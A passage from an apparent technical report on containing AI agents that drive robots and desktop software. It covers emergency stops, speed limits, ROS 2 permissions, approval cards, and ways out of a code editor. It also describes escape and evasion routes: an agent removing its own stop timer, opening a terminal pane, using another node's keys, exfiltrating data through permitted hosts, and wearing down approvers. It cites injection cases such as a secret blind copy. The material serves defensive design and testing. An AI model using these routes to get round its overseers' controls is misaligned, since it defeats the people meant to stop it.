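Reversing the digits proves only that a program is running and can reach the robot. The harness can answer correctly while the model steers Spot towards a staircase. The endpoint is more useful in a separate program that gives a stop button to a person who can see the robot.

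The timeout also has to be short, but Spot allows up to 65,530 seconds (about 18 hours) for one kind of endpoint, which it verifies in firmware. Since software version 3.3, an operator can run Spot without any emergency-stop endpoint.

The more flexible replacement in the same version lets a program specify a series of actions for Spot to take if the program stops checking in. In an example from Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service*, Spot records an event after 10 seconds, starts to return automatically after 15, shuts off its motors after 25 and turns itself off after 60. Spot creates simple policies like this when a program acquires a lease or registers an endpoint, but programs may remove them, so an agent with access to the full interface could remove the timer meant to stop it.

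One of Spot's protections works without any program checking in. According to Boston Dynamics' *Electrical Interface*, the caps over the robot's payload ports complete an electrical circuit, and if a cap comes loose, the robot disables motor power and sits down.

### Limits that apply to any motion

Industrial robot arms go further in separating the program that plans a motion from the equipment that limits it. The planning program sends the motors a path to follow, while a *safety-rated controller* independently measures the arm's position and speed and stops the arm if either exceeds a limit. The controller works the same way whether the planner is a hand-written script or a neural network, because it responds to the arm's actual motion.

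The main international standard for these arms is ISO 10218, which has two parts, one for the robot and one for the installation around it. ISO published new editions of both in February 2025. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists some of the safety functions in the second part:

| Safety function | Required? | Intended result | Default performance level |
|---|---|---|---|
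| Emergency stop | Always | All hazardous functions stop | c |
| Protective stop | Always | The hazardous functions covered by the protective device stop | d |
| Enabling function | Under certain conditions | A protective stop | d |
| Reduced speed | Always | Speed stays at or below a set limit of no more than 250 mm/s | d |

The performance level grades how reliably a function must work, from a to e (most reliable). Designers can depart from the defaults after a fuller risk assessment. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two of the automation company's specialists before the standard was published, gives one of the accepted options as fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. That limit equals one dangerous failure in about 2.3 million hours, or 258 years of continuous operation. Nobody can state a comparable figure for how reliably a language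 model follows instructions, because its failures depend on what people write to it.

The reduced-speed limit applies when a person works near the arm in manual mode, for instance to teach it a movement. In automatic operation, the arm may move much faster while a fence or sensors keep people away. If people share the space, the installation can slow the arm as someone approaches or limit the force of any contact.

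The 2025 edition gives limits for both force and pressure. A padded arm pressing with 100 newtons over 10 square centimetres exerts a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre. The same force through a tool edge of 0.1 square centimetres exerts 1,000. A force limit that makes contact with the padded arm tolerable may therefore give little protection when the gripper holds a knife.

Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) lists mechanical, electro-mechanical and software-based ways to limit a robot's workspace. A steel block in a joint's path is an architectural guarantee because no command can move the joint through it. A speed limit is a policy check by the definitions used here, since the motors could go faster. But it checks a measured speed, whereas a rule about clicks depends on a prediction of what each click will do.

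These limits hold only if the agent can't alter them. The robot's installers set them, and the program that carries out the model's task shouldn't have access to that configuration.

A person teaching the arm also holds an *enabling switch*, usually on a hand-held control. The common design has three positions, and the arm can move only while the person holds the switch in the middle one. Releasing the switch and squeezing it hard both stop the arm, because a frightened person may do either. The switch doesn't start any motion itself. It works like an approval that ends as soon as the person lets go, whereas "Always allow" in Codex remains in force after the user leaves the room.

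The standard's first part excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, so it doesn't cover a household robot driven by a language model. The EU listed both parts in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026, so industrial arms built to them are now legally presumed to meet the safety requirements they cover.

### How far an arm travels before it stops

A *watchdog* is a timer that stops a machine if an expected signal doesn't arrive. Assume that an arm is moving at 250 mm/s when its planner freezes, and that the watchdog acts 0.5 seconds later. Before braking begins, the arm travels

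250 mm/s × 0.5 s = 125 mm.

It then needs room to brake. If it slows at a steady 1,250 mm/s², the braking distance is

250² / (2 × 1,250) = 25 mm,

for a total of 150 mm. Most of that distance comes from the delay, so a faster watchdog would help more than stronger brakes.

| Time before braking begins | Travel at 250 mm/s | Travel at 1,000 mm/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 25 mm | 100 mm |
| 0.5 s | 125 mm | 500 mm |
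| 6.51 s | 1,628 mm | 6,510 mm |

The last row uses the average gap between observation and action that Xu measured for a desktop agent. Even at the reduced speed, an arm that relied on such a model to detect a person would travel more than a metre and a half before stopping.

The calculation also holds only if the watchdog and the speed limit are both independent of the planner. Otherwise, the planner could command a higher speed just before it freezes, or its freeze could disable the watchdog and leave the arm moving until it hits something.

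Real robots take some distance to stop. According to Standard Bots' *Safety*, the emergency stop on one commercial arm slows it under control before cutting power and engaging the brakes. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* tells users of its four-legged robot to assume a stopping distance of up to about a metre on flat ground, and more on slopes.

### A simple controller that takes over from a complex one

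Stopping a robot isn't always safe. A drone that cuts its motors falls, so it needs a backup controller that can keep it in the air. The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a simple, verified one. The complex controller runs the machine as long as it stays in states from which the simple one could recover. A small decision module monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller before the machine leaves those states.

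Suppose the arm above uses braking as its simple controller, the decision module checks every 0.02 seconds, and an independent limit keeps the speed at or below 250 mm/s. The arm can travel at most 5 mm between checks and needs 25 mm to brake. If a check finds less than 30 mm between the arm and a barrier, the module has to brake immediately. If it finds 30 mm or more, the complex controller can continue until the next check, whatever it commands.

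Engineers then have to verify the braking, the decision module and the figures behind the 30 mm, but not the complex controller. That makes Simplex attractive for neural networks, which nobody knows how to verify at that scale. The guarantee fails if the sensor misjudges the distance or a heavy load weakens the braking.

AEGIS, which researchers published in late 2025, applies a related idea to *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into robot movements. It puts a layer between the model and the arm that adjusts each movement instead of switching controllers. The layer uses a control barrier function, a quantity h that stays at or above zero while the arm is safe. If h is the distance left before the arm comes too close to an obstacle, the layer can enforce the rule

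speed towards the obstacle ≤ α × h,

where α is a constant chosen by the designer. With α = 2 per second and 50 mm left, the arm may approach at no more than 100 mm/s. With 10 mm left, it may approach at 20 mm/s. If the model requests 250 mm/s, the layer substitutes the nearest movement that satisfies the rule.

The mathematics holds for any model output, but AEGIS has to find the obstacles in camera images, and the rule doesn't protect a glass that AEGIS misses. A safety-rated controller avoids this weakness for speed and joint position because it reads them from the arm's own sensors.

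RoboGuard, which researchers at the University of Pennsylvania released in 2025, checks a robot's plans, not its individual movements. Some of the same researchers had shown in 2024 that they could persuade the language models controlling robots to carry out harmful requests. In RoboGuard, a second language model, which isn't given the user's request, turns general safety rules written in advance into specific ones for the robot's surroundings. For example, a rule against blocking exits might become a rule against parking in front of a particular door. Ordinary software then compares the plan with the specific rules and changes the plan where it breaks them.

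RoboGuard's developers report that it cut the share of unsafe plans the robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%. The remaining failures are still too frequent for a robot that could crush somebody's hand. Like Google's critic model for Chrome, the second model is hard to attack directly but can still make mistakes. The robot still needs a speed limit, and RoboGuard is most useful for harms that the limit can't prevent, such as slowly carrying a dangerous object to the wrong person.

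### Which program may publish to a motor

Many robots run on ROS 2, which is open-source robotics software. A ROS 2 application consists of *nodes*, which are programs that each do one job. Nodes communicate through named channels called *topics*. A camera node publishes images to one topic, and every node that subscribes to that topic receives them. A wheel controller may subscribe to a velocity topic and turn the wheels at whatever speed it receives.

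By default, any node that can reach the network can publish to that velocity topic and drive the robot, which is another case of ambient authority. Goerke, Timmermann and Baumgart conclude in *Who Controls Your Robot?* that neither ROS 2 nor its predecessor protects against attackers on the network in its default configuration.

SROS2 is a set of tools for turning on the security features of the communication system beneath ROS 2. *SROS2* (2022) presents the tools as a way to make those features usable by robot developers. The robot's owner acts as a certificate authority and gives each participant a certificate that proves its identity. Each participant also gets a signed file that sets the rules for the whole network and another that lists the topics it may read from or write to, as ROS 2's design documents describe. SROS2 also encrypts the messages.

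If a language model controls a robot's planning node, the owner could let that node publish only to a topic called "requested velocity". A second node, the limiter, reads the requests, reduces any speed that is too high, and publishes to the topic that the wheels obey. If only the limiter has permission to write to the wheel topic, it acts as a broker. Letting the planner write to the wheel topic directly would give much weaker protection, because SROS2 checks which topic a message is for, not whether the speed in it is safe.

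The separation between the planner and the limiter can fail if the two nodes share an identity. ROS 2 may combine several nodes into one participant for performance, and permissions apply to the whole participant. The planner and the limiter should therefore run as separate participants.

In *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (2022), Deng, Xu and colleagues tested whether SROS2 enforces its permissions. ROS 2 has more than 500,000 lines of code, too many to analyse as a whole, so they extracted the functions involved in communication between nodes and described them in a formal language. They then used a model checker, a program that explores the possible states of such a description, to search for states that broke the security rules.

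It found four vulnerabilities. An attacker could use them to send messages to forbidden topics, receive confidential messages or learn about the system's security settings. The researchers confirmed the attacks in simulation and on physical robots, using four applications from Open Robotics and Amazon. They repeated each attack 100 times, according to the project's website, *secure sros2*. A single malicious robot could shut down the whole system or make other robots crash.

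The attacker in this study already controls one robot in the system and can read the certificates stored on it. An AI agent with a shell on a robot's computer would be in much the same position. Its permission file confines it only if SROS2 enforces the file correctly. An agent that could read another node's keys could also use that node's permissions.

In October 2021, victomteng1997 warned SROS2's developers in *Security vulnerabilities due to the lack of revocation and validation processes* about expired permission files and the lack of any way to revoke certificates. After an owner withdrew permissions, a robot could still hold an older, more permissive file with a valid signature. Spot's leases avoid this problem because a newer lease number automatically overrides an older one.

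In July 2022, the ROS 2 project added certificate revocation to its development version and planned to include it in the next stable release. Deng and colleagues describe the changes as temporary, because a complete fix would require redesigning SROS2's access control. They propose encrypting each message so that only the intended recipients can read it, and provide a separate library that does this without changes to ROS 2.

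Many robots may not use SROS2 at all. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, reports that teams skip it because of the work of configuring it and managing certificates. Others enable only part of it and believe they are protected. A bridge to robots that still run the original ROS can also undo the protection, because messages on the original ROS side have no comparable security.

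### Using these methods for software agents

Exclusive leases would help agents that share a screen with a person. Claude Code's lock keeps out only other Claude Code sessions. A compositor could instead issue a numbered lease on each window and raise the number whenever the user takes over. If a click the agent chose before the takeover arrived afterward, it would carry the old number and the compositor would refuse it. This would close one of the gaps in Android's live view, which relies on the assistant to stop sending actions.

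Command timeouts suit desktop agents less well than robots. A robot's fast controller can renew short-lived commands many times a second, but most desktop agents use models that take several seconds to answer. If a click expired one second after the screenshot, these agents would never deliver one. A timeout is more useful for the channel as a whole, so that an agent loses access to the window if its harness crashes or loses contact with its supervisor.

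The independent limits used on robots also work for software agents when the harm can be measured. A bank can cap an agent's card at $50 a day, and the cap holds whatever the model outputs and whichever shop it uses. A mail server can limit how many messages an agent sends in an hour. Speed and force give a fair indication of how badly a robot arm can injure someone, but no similar measurement exists for the contents of an email.

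Failing closed is usually easier in software than in robots. If a broker refuses a click, the document normally stays as it was, but cutting power to a walking robot makes it fall. However, a robot's effects are mostly limited to what it can reach, while one email can do damage anywhere.

The largest difference between robots and software agents is that a program can start other programs, so a list of an agent's effect channels may be out of date after its first permitted click. Since a motor can't start another motor, an engineer can count the actuators on a robot arm, limit each one and know that the list is complete, as long as the arm can't reach another machine's controls.

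## What an agent can still reach through its target

Suppose an agent's clicks and keystrokes can reach only one window, which belongs to the code editor Visual Studio Code, and this binding never fails. If the agent presses Control and the backtick key, the editor opens a terminal pane inside the same window. On Linux, that pane runs the Bash shell by default, according to ArchWiki's *Visual Studio Code*. The agent can then type any command the user could, without sending keystrokes outside the approved window.

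The main objection to binding an agent's input to one program is that the program may respond to a keystroke by starting other programs, opening files or contacting other computers. By Lampson's rule of transitivity, anyone who wants to confine the agent has to confine that program too.

### Ways out of a code editor

Each route needs its own control, and each control takes away something that programmers use.

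| Route out of the editor | Control that closes it | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal pane, build tasks and extensions | Operating-system limits on the editor and every program it starts | Tools installed outside the sandbox |
| File dialog | File permissions that cover only the project folder | Files elsewhere, unless the user adds them |
| Links | A broker that opens approved addresses in a separate browser | Sign-ins that rely on the user's own browser |
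| Network connections | A list of permitted hosts | Packages and documentation from other sites |
| Clipboard | A transfer that only the user can start | Unattended copying between programs |

Several coding agents already run their shell commands in a sandbox. In Claude Code, the user chooses which files and network domains commands can access, and the operating system enforces that choice for every Bash command and the programs it starts (*Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*). The code editor Zed has had a similar sandbox on by default since release 1.14. Kilo's user has to turn the sandbox on, but Kilo then refuses to run a tool if the operating system can't enforce the sandbox (*Sandboxing*). In VS Code, the limits apply even to commands the user has approved, according to *Manage approvals and permissions*.

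These sandboxes cover the agent's own tools. VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* describes limits on the shell commands that Copilot runs with its default tools, and Zed restricts only its agent's terminal and fetch tools. An agent that types into the editor's terminal pane uses none of these tools. The editor can't easily tell the agent's keystrokes from the user's, so commands typed there presumably run with the user's full authority.

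The operator has to sandbox the whole editor, because build tasks, debuggers and extensions can start programs even if the terminal pane is hidden. Sandboxing is inconvenient. In 2019, someone who had installed VS Code as a Flatpak package complained that many extensions failed because of problems with tools on the host. Larsson (2019), in *my experience with running vs code (or any IDE) from flatpak*, acknowledged that any editor that runs add-on code has this problem.

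The package also has permission to start programs outside its sandbox, according to a reply in the forum thread *Permissions and Forced Sandboxing*. The editor doesn't do this automatically, but an agent with a terminal could probably do it by typing a command. To confine the agent, the operator would have to remove the permission and install compilers and other tools inside the sandbox.

File limits have to cover reading as well as writing. Kilo restricts only writing, so its agent can open any file that the user can, including private keys, and pass the contents to the model. Writing inside the project carries the same delayed risk as writing to any shared folder, since the agent could alter a build script that runs later. Zed protects the project's Git metadata from the agent's commands. Git, the version-control program, can run scripts stored there when the user commits a change.

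*Design of the EROS Trusted Window System* (Shapiro, Vanderburgh and colleagues, 2004) describes a file dialog for EROS, a research operating system built on capabilities. The dialog belongs to a separate SaveAs program, which alone holds a capability to the user's files. Another application can imitate the dialog convincingly but still can't reach the files. A code editor could receive files the same way, one at a time, as the user selects them. The dialog would have to be outside the agent's bound surface, because an agent that could click in it could select any file itself.

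A link in a project's documentation normally opens in the user's own browser, which is logged in to other services. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested browser agents in simulated signed-in sessions and found that text on one page could lead them to grant a third party access to the user's account, which the user's task hadn't mentioned. A link broker would receive each address from the editor, check it against a list, and open it in a browser profile with no logins.

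The broker should also refuse addresses that start other programs, such as mail or video-call programs. Even an ordinary web address can leak data, because an agent can put a password in the part after the host name. The broker therefore has to check which site will receive the request, even if the agent never sees the page.

Lists of permitted hosts are useful but coarse. A sample configuration from Zed permits github.com and the npm package registry, which many programming projects need. But GitHub also hosts other people's projects. If a hostile instruction gave the agent credentials for another account, the agent could upload the user's private code to that account without contacting a forbidden host. VS Code's Copilot sandbox permits outbound connections by default, so the operator has to restrict them. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that its supposedly isolated agents had in July reached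 the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, over a network.

### A clipboard transfer that only the user can start

Disabling the clipboard entirely would be a poor solution, because an editor is hard to use without copy and paste. The danger is in text passing between the editor and other programs. On X, a program can request the clipboard's contents at any time, and Shapiro and colleagues point out that the server can't determine whether the user authorised the request. Windows has a similar problem, because all desktops in a window station share a clipboard.

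The EROS window system permits no communication between applications through the display server unless the server can trace it to a user's action. When the user copies a line from the editor to a mail program, the transfer works like this:

1. The user selects the line and presses the copy shortcut. The display server recognises the shortcut and records which window the text will come from. It tells the mail program nothing.
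2. The user moves to the mail program and presses Control and V. The server treats this keystroke as permission for a transfer from the editor to the mail program.
3. The server creates a region of memory, and the editor writes the text there.
4. The server freezes the region so that neither program can change it, and then gives the mail program access.

Menus are more difficult because the server can't identify the "Paste" item. The application has to mark that item with a special invisible window, and a click that passes through it authorises the transfer. A hostile application could slide such a window under the pointer just before a click. To guard against this, the server shows a distinctive pointer over these windows and ignores the click unless that pointer has been visible for a minimum time.

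The scheme works only if the server can identify which keystrokes and clicks came from the user. In EROS, a helper process reads each input device and posts its events to the server through a capability. Applications make their requests through different capabilities, so they cannot submit a Control-V as if it came from the keyboard.

The protection would fail if synthetic input could produce this gesture. For example, if the user had copied a password from a password manager, an agent that could send a trusted Control-V could paste it into the editor and read it in the next screenshot. A desktop agent therefore needs input that can operate the editor but never authorises a transfer between programs. A compositor could enforce this for libei input, which it can identify, but not reliably for uinput.

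The agent still needs to copy and paste within the editor. Qubes OS, an operating system that runs applications in separate virtual machines called qubes, allows this by giving each qube its own clipboard. Qubes OS's *How to copy and paste text* describes how a user moves text between qubes. Suppose the editor and agent are in one qube and the user's mail is in another. The user copies the text normally, then presses Ctrl+Shift+C to put it on a global clipboard. After selecting the mail program, the user presses Ctrl+Shift+V, which moves the text to the mail qube's clipboard and clears the global one, and then pastes normally.

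An agent inside the editor's qube can make the ordinary copy, but it shouldn't be able to press the two special shortcuts, because the trusted desktop handles those and a key event generated inside a qube stays there. An agent's harness running on the trusted desktop could press them, so the operator has to keep the harness inside the qube. A remote-desktop viewer that synchronises clipboards would also bypass this protection by transferring the text without the shortcuts.

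Even a genuine user gesture can send text to the wrong window. By default, a new window in Qubes takes the focus, so a hostile qube could open one just before the user presses Control, Shift and V, and receive the password. The same race misdirects an agent's click, but here a person is the one acting on an outdated view of the screen. The Qubes OS project suggests changing the focus setting but hasn't confirmed that this prevents every such attack.

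Nitpicker, a window system that Norman Feske and Christian Helmuth presented in 2005, helps the user see which program a gesture will affect. It labels windows itself and can dim every window that doesn't have the focus. Labels help against a program that imitates another one, but they are less useful if the focus changes a split second before a keystroke. Nitpicker has about 1,500 lines of code, and the EROS display system has fewer than 4,500. Both are short enough for an engineer to check thoroughly, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended for any protection mechanism.

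The gesture authorises a transfer without confirming its contents. The Qubes notification shows the number of bytes copied but not the text, so a hostile editor extension could swap in other text of the same length just before the user copies it out. Qubes OS advises users to copy only from more trusted qubes to less trusted ones, because pasted data could exploit a flaw in the receiving program. A user who wants to paste an agent's work into a company email has to copy in the opposite direction.

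### When the harm stays inside the target

An agent can cause harm without leaving its target. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to submit a contact form with a name and a message. The page looks ordinary, but the form has a hidden field that sends the message to an attacker's address. The agent fills in the visible fields and clicks Submit, as the user asked, and the attacker receives the message even though the agent clicked the right button in the right tab.

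A confirmation prompt doesn't help if it only repeats the button's label, because "Submit" matches the task and the user approves it. Irshad and colleagues argue that the confirmation must show the real recipient. In their design, trusted code reads the form's fields just before the click and finds the hidden address. Since the user never mentioned that address, the code marks the action as elevated risk. It then displays the recipient on a card in the browser's own interface, where the page can't alter it, with Deny as the default.

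The page might still change the address after the user approves, so the browser inspects the outgoing request and cancels it if the recipient or amount differs from what the card showed. This applies the same principle as testing a condition at the moment of a click, but to the request the click produces.

Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks:

| Confirmation | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
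|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Prompt based on the page's label | 72% | 77% |
| Card based on the actual action | 0% | 78% |

The approver in these tests was a program that rejected everything the card marked as an elevated risk. The 0% therefore measures how well the software detected these attacks, not how often a person would read the warning. The card also appeared almost once per legitimate task, often enough that some users would probably start approving it by habit.

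The card can show only what the browser can read. If the attacker owns the website, the server can forward the message after receiving it, so the form doesn't need a hidden address. The card would then show the website's own domain, which the user already expects to see.

The code editor has a similar weakness. Its publish button sends changes to whatever address the project's settings specify, and a hostile instruction may have led the agent to change that address. A useful confirmation would show the destination and the files, since a prompt that reads only "Publish changes?" wouldn't reveal where they are going.

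*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) measured how much the source of an action's description affects approval decisions. In its example, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent secretly adds a blind copy to an attacker. All 15 language models tested as approvers allowed the email when they saw the agent's own description, but refused it when they saw a card generated from the actual email command. Across a larger set of attacks, the card raised the detection rate from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a placeholder in the test material.

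Kodathala and colleagues conclude that an approval protects the user only if a compromised agent can't produce it and if it is bound to the exact action that runs. The first condition is the same rule that applies to the clipboard gesture. An agent can press an Approve button inside its own window, so the approval card has to appear on a surface that the agent's input can't reach. Even then, an agent can send repeated requests until the user gives in, which worked 45% to 60% of the time with a simulated human approver.

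A card can also describe one action accurately without showing that it completes a harmful sequence. An agent might have permission to read a customer list, write a summary and publish a document, while the user has forbidden it to publish customer data. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends that the card quote the user's original restriction and describe the combined effect of the pending action and the earlier ones. The user should be able to inspect the recorded events behind each claim. This would address a gap in Liu and colleagues' check, which judges each click separately, but it depends on a complete record of the agent's actions.

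Some actions don't need a person's judgement. Hossen moved the check to the service that grants access. The service compared each request with what the user's task had authorised before the agent started. It rejected all 70 unauthorised requests and accepted every request in the control runs, where the task named the action. This works even if the agent has been misled, but the service has to support the check, and somebody has to translate the task into a list of permitted requests.

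### Testing a confinement claim

An architectural guarantee has to hold whatever the model outputs, so testers should send actions straight to the channel instead of waiting for a model to misbehave. For the code editor, these should include points outside the window, the process IDs of other programs, and every shortcut that might open a terminal or a launcher. Four tests cover the main routes:

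| Test | Preparation | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy windows | Place windows that log all input beside, behind and on top of the editor | A decoy records an event |
| Clipboard marker | Copy one random string outside the editor and another inside it | Either string appears on the other side |
| New processes | Record every program that starts and which program started it | A program starts outside the permitted sandbox |
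| Missing target | Close the editor during an action and put a decoy in its place | The channel reports success, or the decoy records an event |

In the last test, the tester should close the editor at several different moments, such as after the screenshot but before the click, between pressing and releasing the mouse button, and halfway through a typed word. Reopening the editor is also useful, because Windows reuses handles. The tester should also stop the broker during an action to see whether the harness switches to session-wide input.

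An empty log could mean the logger is broken. To rule this out, the tester can repeat the actions with ordinary session-wide input, which should produce events in the decoys. The tester must also check that the agent can still complete a permitted task, since a channel that delivered nothing would pass all four tests. Hossen's control runs serve the same purpose.

Tests should record effects where they would arrive, because an agent may report an action it never performed. Irshad and colleagues counted only the form submissions that their server recorded. They also had to discard an early run because two test programs had used the same network port and mixed up their results. For the editor, the tester can run a server outside the sandbox, place a random string in a project file, and log every connection and any copy of the string that arrives. Each run needs a different string so that a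 delayed request can't be mistaken for a new one.

A clean result can't prove that the channel never fails because, as with Xu's 30 runs without a false alarm, a rare fault may not have appeared. A fault that occurs at random once in 100 attempts has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 300 attempts (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). An attacker also wouldn't choose actions at random, but would look for an input that the tester hadn't tried.

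The four tests also miss some cases. Watching for new processes doesn't detect a request to a program that is already running, such as a request for an open browser to open another tab. It also doesn't detect a script that the agent changes today and the user runs tomorrow. Searching for a random string fails if the agent encodes the string before sending it.

Covert channels are even harder to detect. In Lampson's example, a program sends a signal by changing how fast the machine runs. Shapiro and colleagues designed the EROS display server to reduce such signals. They suspected that it allowed less covert communication than the X Window System, but they didn't try to prove it.
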